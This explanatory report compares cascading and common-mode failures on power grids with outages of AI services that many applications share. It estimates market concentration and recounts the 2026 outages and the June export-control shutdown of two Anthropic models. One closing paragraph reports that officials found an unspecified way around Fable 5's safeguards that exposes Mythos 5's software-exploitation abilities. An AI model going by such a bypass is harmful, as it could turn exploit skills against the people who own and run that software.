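# Cascading Failure When Many Applications Depend on a Few Foundation Models

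## What do cascade, common-mode failure and N-1 mean for AI models?

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which developers build many different applications. One model may draft contracts for a law firm, answer a shop's customers and write another company's software. Most of these developers rent access to the model from a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that runs it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields now depend on a small number of such models, so a fault in one model can reach every application built on it.

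Power grids face a comparable danger, since losing a few lines can black out several states. Grid engineers have studied the problem for decades and have fairly exact terms for it. Many of those terms also apply to AI, though some only loosely.

### The layers beneath a call

When someone types a question into an application, the application adds its own instructions and sends the whole text to the provider's API (application programming interface, the address where one program can request work from another). Programmers refer to this request as a call. The provider's computers run the text through the model and send back an answer, usually within seconds. The application is only the top layer of the system that produces the answer.

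Beneath it there is often a gateway, software that passes each call to one of several models, or a reseller, a company that sells access to someone else's model. The next layer is the provider's serving system, which consists of a load balancer that spreads calls over many servers and the programs on those servers that compute the answers. The servers hold copies of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and determine how the model responds. All of this runs on a cloud platform and a network. The bottom layer is a data centre with its chips, cooling and electricity supply.

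A layer can have several suppliers. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic said that customers reach its Claude models through its own API, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, and that the models run on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. A customer who moves from Bedrock to Vertex AI changes reseller and perhaps chips, but still depends on the same weights if the model is the same. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers, who may switch vendors without changing their exposure because both vendors use the same underlying model.

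A part's failure domain is everything that stops working when that part fails. A bug in one application affects only that application's users. If a reseller goes down, so does every application that reaches the model through it, while customers with a direct contract keep their service. A defect in a model's weights is present however customers reach the model and whatever chips it runs on. A fire in a data centre can stop several unrelated models that run there, while a copy of one of them keeps working elsewhere. Because these domains overlap, the number of suppliers a customer has is a poor measure of how many independent things it relies on.

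### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the largest blackout in North American history almost second by second. The blackout began on a warm but fairly ordinary afternoon.

The trouble started in the control room of FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid in northern Ohio. At 14:14 the software that raised an alarm whenever a line or generator failed stalled, and nobody noticed. Its server failed at 14:41. The software moved automatically to a backup server but remained stalled, and at 14:54 the backup failed too. Until about 15:42 the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The regional coordinator was also supposed to monitor the grid, but an analyst there had turned off a monitoring tool's automatic runs while fixing the tool and forgot to turn them back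 on before going to lunch.

Meanwhile, power lines began to fail. Overhead lines heat up and sag as they carry more current, and FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath several of them. At 15:05 a high-voltage line carrying only 44% of its rated load touched a tree and tripped, meaning that automatic switches disconnected it. Its power shifted at once to neighbouring lines. A second line, now hotter and sagging lower, hit a tree at 15:32 while at 88% of its rating, and a third did the same at 15:41 while at 93% of its emergency rating.

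As each large line failed, more load shifted onto a network of smaller lines that could not carry it. Sixteen of these eventually failed, the first at 15:39, shortly before the third large line. At 16:05:57 a fourth large line, between the Sammis power plant and the Star substation, tripped without touching a tree. It was carrying more than 120% of its rating, and its protective relay (the device that disconnects a line during a short circuit) responded to the high current and low voltage as it would to a short circuit.

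After that, the failure could spread without further accidents, because each trip shifted more load onto the equipment still running. Within about seven minutes it spread from Ohio across much of the northeastern United States and into Ontario. By 16:13, at least 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The affected area had an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

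This is a cascade, a sequence in which one failure causes the next, usually by shifting load or passing on errors. The task force judged that people cannot stop a cascade on a grid once it has started. Distance, stronger lines to the south and west, and automatic equipment that split the grid into pieces and cut off some customers to save the others all helped limit this one. Engineers call cutting off customers in this way load shedding, and it helped most of New England keep its power. The task force calculated that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron earlier that afternoon, before the Sammis-Star line failed. That is about a fortieth of the demand in the area that the blackout eventually hit. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for doing this, and its operators never tried it by hand because they did not understand what was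 happening.

### Why protection has to come first

A contingency is the sudden loss of one component, such as a generator or a line. Grid planners assume that any component can fail at any time, and they apply the N-1 criterion, which requires a system with N components to keep working after losing any single listed component, including the most important one.

A toy example shows what this costs. Suppose three identical lines feed a city, each able to carry 100 units, and share the load equally. If the city draws 180 units, each line carries 60. Lose one, and the other two carry 90 each, which is tight but fine. If the city draws 240 units, each line carries 80 and every gauge still looks healthy, but now the loss of one line puts 120 on each of the others, and they trip too. For *n* equal lines of capacity *C*, the total load *L* has to satisfy

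*L* ≤ (*n* − 1) × *C*

so with three lines, a third of the capacity must stand unused on a normal day. Real grids are messier, because power divides among lines according to their electrical properties, and operators use software to work through the possible losses one at a time.

The unused capacity has to be there before the fault. Electricity moves at close to the speed of light and spreads over every open path, so the load has already moved by the time an operator has read the alarm. The operator can still prepare for the next loss. The rules of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's standards body, allowed at most 30 minutes to return the system to a state in which it could survive another loss. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes how planners rehearse this with "N-1-1" studies, in which they simulate one loss, make the permitted corrections, and then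 simulate a second.

The Ohio failures show how thin that margin can be. FirstEnergy's system met the N-1 criterion until the first line failed at 15:05. The rules allowed operators half an hour to meet it again, but the second line failed after 26 minutes. Even operators who knew about the first failure would have been too late if they had used the full half hour, and FirstEnergy's operators did not know about it.

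The same inequality holds for an AI service that spreads its calls over three equal groups of servers. If the groups run close to capacity, losing one overloads the other two, and the provider has to refuse calls or the remaining servers will fail.

### Shared faults and chains of faults

In a common-mode failure, several systems fail together because they share a part, a design or a weakness. Unlike in a cascade, no system's failure causes another's.

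The 2003 blackout included both cascading and common-mode failures. FirstEnergy's alarm program had a backup server to cover the loss of one machine, but the backup took over the same stalled program and failed within 13 minutes. The three lines that hit trees are a mixed case because they shared a weakness, poor tree trimming, and load from the first failure made the second more likely. Overload alone tripped the Sammis-Star line.

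A small AI example of common-mode failure comes from August and early September 2025, when Claude users began to report worse answers. Anthropic's postmortem traced the problem to three separate infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded the model's responses. InfoQ (2025), a trade publication for software developers, pointed out that the bugs lay in routing, in the underlying infrastructure and in the process that compiles the model's code for its chips, and that heavy demand caused none of them. Unrelated applications could therefore get poor answers in the same weeks because they all called Claude. The problem was hard to notice because the first complaints looked like ordinary variation in user feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only when they became more frequent in late August. Most monitoring easily detects a crashed server but misses one that returns slightly worse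 text.

Two incidents on 12 and 13 January 2026, which together lasted about two hours, showed the beginnings of a cascade. According to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), the settings on some servers did not match, so the load balancer distributed calls unevenly and overloaded part of the system. Users of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's models, got errors. One fault caused another by moving load, the same mechanism that brought down the Ohio lines, but the chain was very short and stayed inside one provider. It would have become a cascade on the scale of 2003 only if the overloaded servers had shifted their work onto healthy ones and made those fail too.

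Writers on AI risk often blur the distinction between cascades and common-mode failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes faults in a model as able to "propagate" across applications, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, uses the same verb for a flaw at a large provider. By the engineers' definition, a fault that reaches many applications from a shared source is a common-mode failure, and it becomes a cascade only when the failure of one application brings down something else. The insurance paper does separate the two elsewhere, listing dependence on a few providers as a single point of failure and trouble that arises from agents interacting with each other as a different risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a case that is harder to classify, in which several different models fail at about the same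 time. The cause could be a shared weakness or a chain of failures, and the timing alone cannot settle which. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that correlation between failures does not demonstrate a cascade.

Cascades and common-mode failures need different defenses. Spare capacity and load shedding help against a cascade because they keep load from piling up on the surviving servers. They don't help against a common-mode failure such as a shared bug, since the spare servers run the same code. A backup with different weights or software, or an earlier version without the bug, can help. Grid planners face the same problem where two lines hang from the same towers, because a single lightning strike can take out both. In some such places, operators prepare to lose both lines at once.

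The remedies can also interfere with each other. Failover, the automatic switch to another model or provider when the first one fails, protects a customer from a fault in the first model but sends that customer's load elsewhere. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of incidents in a working AI service, recommends failover by default, together with routing that accounts for free chip capacity. Without such routing, failover could move an overload from one model or provider to another.

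### Grid terms and their AI counterparts

| On the grid | Nearest counterpart in AI | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | A group of servers running a model | Fairly close, but one model's answers do not replace another's as neatly as one plant's power replaces another's |
| Line | Network links, with the gateways and load balancers that route calls | Partial: software chooses the path of a call, while physics divides the flow of power |
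| Reserve | Spare servers at a provider, or a second model that a customer can switch to | Partial: each company decides how much to keep |
| Load shedding | Rate limits and refused calls | Partial: each provider decides whom to cut off |
| Operator | Each provider's engineers, who watch their own service | None across providers |
| Reliability standard | Providers' own targets and contracts | None that obliges a model service to survive the loss of a listed component |

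The two rows marked "none" matter most for a failure that crosses company boundaries. In 2003 North America had about 140 control areas, each with an operator who balanced supply and demand, and 18 reliability coordinators who watched over wider regions. They failed badly in that year's blackout, but nobody has an equivalent job for foundation models. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which is about British financial regulation, describes the result as a shared dependency that no firm building on the same few models can see from its own position or reduce through its own controls. The grid's standards were detailed in 2003 but voluntary, and NERC relied on peer pressure to enforce them until Congress made compliance compulsory after the blackout.

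## How many applications depend on how few models?

There seems to be no public count of the applications that run on each foundation model. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that companies use the same model across so many sectors that developers, regulators and policymakers struggle to see everything it supports. Spending is easier to measure, so the best evidence on concentration comes from surveys of corporate buyers, payment records and services that pass calls to models. Much of this evidence comes from companies with a stake in the results.

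### Who gets the money

The most detailed recent figures are in Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Menlo, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 55% of what businesses spend on calling language models through APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Menlo also estimated that businesses spend $177 billion a year on all deployed AI, including finished products such as chatbots. The leading labs took 69% of that total, up from 50% the year before.

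According to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI*, from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026), the core data came from a September 2026 survey of 400 US decision-makers. The respondents controlled a little over $4 billion of AI spending, about 2% of the total Menlo estimated.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, found the opposite order. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of businesses' spending on models at about 56%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, the firm polled 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, who expected OpenAI's share to be 53% in 2026 and Anthropic's and Google's to be 18% each. In each investor's survey, the leader was a company that the investor had backed. The two firms surveyed different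 buyers at different times, which may explain much of the gap, but neither survey reliably shows who leads.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, tracks what its business customers buy through payment records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of these customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. One customer can pay several providers, so these shares can overlap.

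Ramp's data cover only its own customers, though, and large companies often buy models on negotiated contracts or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Those purchases also bypass OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' calls to whichever model they choose. In early September 2026, weekly spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter exceeded spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024.

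### One number for concentration

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. The US merger guidelines of 2023 call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Menlo's 2026 shares of API spending give

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

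The remaining 5% went to providers outside the top three, which could add at most 25 points to the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives about 2.5, so the market is as concentrated as one with about 2.5 equal-sized providers. The index also measures exposure to outages. If the provider that received a randomly chosen dollar of spending went offline, 41% of all spending would stop, on average.

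The same calculation works for the other surveys, including an earlier one by Menlo Ventures (2025) that measured how much businesses used each AI company's models in production, regardless of how much they paid.

| Survey | What the shares measure | Shares (%) | Index | Equivalent number of equal providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Use in production | 32, 25, 20, 9, 1 | 2,131 | 4.7 |
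| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | API spending | 40, 27, 21 | 2,770 | 3.6 |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | API spending | 55, 31, 9 | 4,067 | 2.5 |
| a16z, executives' forecast for 2026 | Model spending | 53, 18, 18 | 3,457 | 2.9 |

All four values are slightly low because they leave out the smaller providers. The two investors disagree about which company is ahead, but their figures imply fairly similar concentration. Which company leads hardly affects how much stops at once. The index rose by almost half in a year, based on Menlo's figures.

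### Why market share is a poor guide to risk

Spending can understate how much work depends on a model. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, had 4% of business spending on models in Menlo's 2026 estimates but 19% of usage. Price accounts for nearly all of the difference. According to Guancha, open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), against $0.70 for closed ones. With 19% of the tokens, open models' share of the bill should be

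(0.19 × 0.13) / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 0.04

which matches Menlo's figure. A fault in a cheap model could therefore affect almost five times as much work as its revenue suggests.

Spending is also concentrated among a few buyers. Kharazian found that, in Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. Most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. A provider's share of spending therefore largely reflects its share of AI use by programmers, and says little about how much hospitals or payment systems depend on it.

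In a hypothetical market, provider A has a 55% share, and nearly all its customers are programmers who can wait an hour. Provider B has 2%, but most of a country's banks use its model to check card payments for fraud. If A goes down, many people lose an hour's work, but if B goes down, the banks have to refuse payments or let them through unchecked. Market share is a poor measure of the danger here because the harm depends on which functions stop when the model does.

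Some functions are more concentrated than the market as a whole. Two companies receive 70% of the $34 billion that businesses spend on AI coding tools, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026).

Payment data also doesn't show whether a company is trying out a tool or has built its operations on it. In an August 2026 survey, Marshall asked 169 organisations which platform they mainly used to coordinate AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 75 that had OpenAI's agent tools, 52 called them their primary platform. Only 17 of the 45 that had Anthropic's did, although Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in Ramp's count of paying businesses that month. The gap between having a tool and relying on it is more interesting than the ranking, which may not mean much because the respondents chose to take part and the leading platform had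 changed from one survey to the next.

### The Financial Stability Board's three tests

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a case study of the generative AI supply chain in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The study divides the chain into chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. The FSB judged chips to be the most concentrated layer. It also warned that some technology companies now sell several layers together, which makes it harder for a customer to replace just one.

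The FSB proposed that authorities apply three tests to an AI service:

- **Criticality:** could its failure seriously impair a financial firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations? The answer differs between firms and changes over time.
- **Concentration:** how many services, and especially how many critical ones, depend on a single provider or a few closely connected ones?
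- **Substitutability:** how long would it take to switch to another service, and what would that cost?

None of these necessarily creates a risk to the financial system by itself. The danger comes from a critical service that many firms share and cannot quickly replace. If one company wrote every bank's marketing emails, for example, a one-day outage would do little harm.

Most authorities are still far from able to apply all three tests. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. Only a few authorities assessed how critical AI services were, generally by accepting firms' own ratings. The FSB found little evidence that authorities were examining substitutability in depth.

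Britain has some of the best public data. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that the top three providers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers firms named and 44% of the model providers. According to the FSB, the figure for models was 18% in 2022. These shares measure how often firms named a provider, so a model that handles all of a bank's calls counts the same as one being tested in a back office. Concentration was rising, but criticality still looked low, since firms rated only 12% of their foundation-model uses as highly material.

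In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports from the next survey that outside suppliers provided the AI in 53% of high-materiality systems by 2026. This figure is not comparable with the 2024 finding that a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, because the 2024 figure covered every use. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, adds that three suppliers held 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. About 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported. Four in five had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them much autonomy. This is mildly reassuring, because a firm whose staff still make the decisions is more likely to keep operating without the model.

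### Models inside other companies' products

All these figures assume that buyers know which model they are using. Suppose a hospital buys software for doctors' notes from one vendor and a booking assistant from another. If both vendors resell access to the same model, one bad update to it could break both products, but the hospital's contracts and invoices might not show that the products share a model. In the 2026 British survey, only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to Phoenix.

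Open weights can hide the dependence further. Menlo's 2026 report describes how Cursor, an American company that makes a popular AI coding tool, built on a Chinese open-weight model. According to Guancha, Cursor used another company, Fireworks, to run the model during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers. Because Cursor can run its own version of the weights, an outage at the original Chinese developer wouldn't necessarily affect Cursor's users. But a defect in the original weights could affect them if it survived Cursor's further training, and many of them may not know that Cursor built on a Chinese model.

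Only 10% of AI developers did any further training of this kind in 2026, so most applications probably have much the same weaknesses as the models they use.

A firm that downloads a model's weights may have no contract with the developer, so the developer may not appear in the firm's list of suppliers. The FSB warned that pre-trained models can bring third-party risk even without a formal contract. It suggested that authorities also track how many of the ordinary business applications firms buy from outside rely on AI.

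### Single points of failure, or several providers?

Bengio and colleagues conclude that relying on a small number of models "creates single points of failure". These models come mostly from the United States and China, and the applications they support together affect billions of users. They are also hard to repair, because changing a model after deployment disrupts the services built on it.

The phrase is right for an application that can call only one model, but it seems too strong for the economy as a whole, because many businesses already pay more than one provider. In Kharazian's October data, 56.8% of businesses paid for AI, and the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% of businesses must therefore have paid both, which is about half of those that paid for any AI. Among the large companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 78% used OpenAI's models in production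 and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both.

Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), drawing on Ramp's data, describes businesses readily changing models as performance and prices shift. But choosing a new supplier over a few weeks is much easier than replacing one during an outage. Paying two providers doesn't always give a company a backup either. If its programmers use Claude and its sales team uses ChatGPT, an outage at either provider can stop part of its work.

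New competitors are arriving quickly. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp customers rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, and the average price of tokens fell 21% in a month. The FSB expected open-weight models to reduce dependence on particular providers, because a company can store one and run it on its own computers. In July 2025, six of the 25 highest-ranked language models on LMArena, a public leaderboard, had open licences, though the FSB judged that closed models still generally performed better and had more users.

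So far, though, the open-weight market is no less concentrated than the closed one. Kimi models account for 61% of US business spending on open models, according to Guancha, followed by DeepSeek with 15%, GLM with 11%, Meta's Llama with 7% and Qwen with 3%. The Herfindahl index for those shares is 4,125, slightly higher than for API spending as a whole. Many companies can host Kimi, so one host can fail without stopping the others, but a flaw in a version's weights would be present in every copy of that version.

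## What happened when leading models became unavailable in 2026?

AI services go down fairly often, usually one company's at a time. Two events in 2026 were unusual. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer, and they stayed off for nearly three weeks. On the morning of 3 September, Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT failed within about 80 minutes of each other.

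### How often the services fail

Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, analysed US reports to Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the data covered 471 days, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. They included 3.72 million reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud platforms, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. Ookla counted a day as a disruption day for a service if the service drew more than ten times its median daily number of reports.

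Claude, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT had six disruption days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Of those 51, Claude had 39, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

Claude's figure of 39 disruption days out of 90 probably overstates its problems. Ookla used the median for the whole 471-day period as its baseline, and hardly anyone reported problems with Claude until mid-July 2025, when more people had started using it. Those early months make up about 195 of the days and lower the median. If every one of those days had fewer reports than any later day, the baseline would sit at about the 15th percentile of the later days. A service can therefore collect disruption days on this measure just by gaining users.

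Claude accounts for only part of the increase. The other three services had 12 disruption days in early 2026 and at most six a year earlier, so their count at least doubled. Growth may explain some of that too. ChatGPT had four of the five highest single-day report counts for any AI service, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025, but its median was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier.

All these figures count complaints, which don't measure failures consistently. A company whose software calls a model through an API may never file a report with Downdetector. When a model's answers get only slightly worse, as Claude's did in August 2025, few people complain at first.

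Some of the disruption came from the cloud layer. Ookla singled out an AWS failure on 20 October 2025 and an Azure failure nine days later as faults that AI users could quickly notice. But two services can also have a bad day together by chance. If Claude's 39 disruption days and ChatGPT's two in early 2026 were independent, the expected number of shared days would be

90 × (39/90) × (2/90) ≈ 0.9

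or about one a quarter. Two outages on the same day are therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. Outages that begin within minutes of each other are much better evidence.

### Three outages on 3 September

Claude's errors appeared first. WIRED puts Anthropic's first public notice at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, while Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, has it at 6:26. Anthropic announced 15 minutes later that it had identified the cause, but the errors didn't end until 9:16. The failing models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 to the newest, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, though by 8:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still failing. Several of these models have different weights, so the fault was almost certainly in a layer beneath them. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson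 called it an "infrastructure issue" without naming any outside supplier.

Grok followed at 6:30. The failure took down its website, its phone apps, the version built into the social network X and the separate APIs for the eastern and western United States, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Because both regional APIs stopped that morning, neither could serve as a backup for the other. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its compute centre in Memphis, Tennessee.

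More than an hour later, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex began to fail. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that a routing error had made them unavailable for some users.

| Service | Start (Pacific time) | End | Duration | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 or 6:26 | 9:16, incident closed at 9:23 | Just under 3 hours | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 or 10:07 | About 3½ hours | Outage at the Memphis compute centre |
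| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 or 7:58 | 8:17, 9:15 or 9:55 | 34 minutes to about 2 hours | Routing error |

The reported times differ most for OpenAI's outage. Its spokesperson said the error began at about 7:43 and that engineers had a fix in place by about 8:17. *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) by IsDown, which tracks companies' status pages, gives the same two times but a total duration of about two hours. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) lists the incident as running from 7:58 to 9:55. Most likely, the spokesperson gave the time of the repair and OpenAI kept the incident open until it was sure everything had recovered. OpenAI later added a write-up to its incident page.

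The length of the overlap depends on the end time used. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's outage at 7:43 to Claude's recovery at 9:16. This counts ChatGPT as still failing well after 8:17. If the solution worked immediately, the overlap ended at 8:17 and lasted only 34 minutes.

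Severity labels are no more consistent. OpenAI classed its incident as minor, though IsDown collected complaints from people who couldn't open ChatGPT at all.

### Was Memphis the shared cause?

When several companies in one industry fail together, engineers usually suspect a shared supplier, such as a cloud platform or a content delivery network (a company that passes web traffic between sites and their users). Cloudflare, one of the largest such networks, told the trade publication ITPro that its services were operating normally. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud also reported no downtime. For Microsoft, the evidence is that its public dashboard showed no broad alert, which is weaker than a direct denial. OpenAI blamed an infrastructure provider for an outage on 23 July (OpenAI, 2026) but did not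 mention one this time, which is mild evidence that its own systems were at fault.

Claude and Grok are harder to separate because Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, SpaceXAI. Under agreements made in May 2026, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) quotes these terms from SpaceX's IPO filing. Anthropic signed up for all the capacity at the first site, in Memphis. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), that site has 340 megawatts of power for its computers and as much computing capacity as about 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

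SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because delays and mismatched chips made it hard to link the site to the company's other data centres, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. If Grok no longer runs there, an outage confined to Colossus 1 would have disrupted Claude but not Grok. A single fault could have stopped both only if it reached Colossus II, where Anthropic also rents capacity, or something that serves both sites.

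*SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a later article by 杨 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that construction work accidentally affected a transmission line and caused the Memphis outage. The article, which draws on The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*, adds that SpaceX acknowledged the outage affected customers renting its computers, including Anthropic and Google. People familiar with SpaceX's first two data centres said that they opened with only a fraction of the backup equipment that other large cloud companies install. One failed part could therefore stop an entire cluster, so a site like that doesn't meet the N-1 criterion. SpaceX's new managers have since started adding backup power and cooling, even though this may slow construction.

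This is the best evidence that the Claude and Grok outages shared a cause, but it is second-hand. SpaceXAI's public apology mentioned only "impacted compute partners" (quoted in Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026). Anthropic may not be one of them, since *xAI's Colossus Cluster* (measuredai, 2026) lists other customers, including Google and Cursor. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED. Even if Anthropic did lose computers in Memphis, it might have been using them for research rather than to serve customers.

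The start times don't settle the matter. CircleID calls Grok's failure the earliest confirmed, but lists Claude's errors as starting seven minutes earlier. ITPro reports problems at all three providers from about 6:30, but OpenAI's started later. A company's listed start time may be when somebody noticed the problem, and a power failure shortly before 6:23 would be consistent with either Claude or Grok failing first.

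Most Claude models were working again by 8:25, an hour and 40 minutes before Grok. Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it may have lost only part of its capacity and shifted the work elsewhere. An unrelated fault at Anthropic could also explain the earlier recovery, but a shared cause for Claude and Grok seems more likely than not. That would make their outages a common-mode failure at the data-centre layer. Customers who bought quite different models from the two companies could still have depended on one power line.

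Coincidence is a simpler explanation for ChatGPT's outage than a cascade. OpenAI attributed the outage to a routing error, which can do damage without a surge in traffic. On 14 July, according to OpenAI (2026), a change to its own routing settings had overloaded part of its capacity. Some users on X suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, according to ITPro. The order of events allows this, but nobody has published traffic figures that show a surge before 7:43.

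Google's Gemini may not have failed. Complaints about it jumped on Downdetector, but 9to5Google noted that Google never reported an outage, and CircleID found no Gemini incident in Google's service history for that day. Perhaps some people had minor problems with Gemini, or blamed it for a failure in another company's product. These two cases are hard to distinguish using data like Ookla's.

### What the outages did to customers

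Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several companies, confirmed that it had an outage on 3 September and attributed it to the failures of Grok and Claude, 9to5Google reported. A programmer who switched from Claude to Grok that morning may only have moved to another model that depended on computers in Memphis. Cursor also had unusually close ties to SpaceX. It had trained one of its models at Colossus II, and SpaceX announced in June that it would buy the company, according to measuredai.

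University of Iowa ITS, the university's computing department, had seen no direct effect on people on campus when it posted its notice, but at Duke University the outage disrupted ChatGPT Edu and DukeGPT, two AI services that the university offers. Duke IT's *AI* (2026), the staff's incident log, opens at 8:11 Pacific time, 28 minutes after OpenAI's error began and six minutes before OpenAI says it had a solution in place. Staff added Claude at 8:29, when most Claude models had already recovered. OpenAI's spokesperson said the error lasted 34 minutes, but Duke kept its incident open for more than three hours, until 11:33, partly to be sure the service had recovered.

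Having accounts with several providers helps only if an application can switch between them. Ticong points out that an application built around one company's API stays down until engineers reroute it or the original service returns, unless its developers have already set up failover logic. Even with failover, the second model may lack the right permissions or the earlier part of a conversation. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model on an ordinary day to see whether employees can finish the same task without it.

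Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that when providers don't explain overlapping failures clearly, customers can't tell how likely they are to recur. For example, a bank choosing a backup for Claude would want to know whether Grok failed for the same reason, but it can't find out from the public statements.

### A legal order on 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national-security export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to them. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone as a result,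 and it did so that night.

Customers therefore had a few hours' notice at most, and probably none. Other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 is built on it, with safeguards meant to keep users from accessing those abilities. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in one narrow case and could bring out similar abilities in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

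The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but none was nearly as broad as this order.

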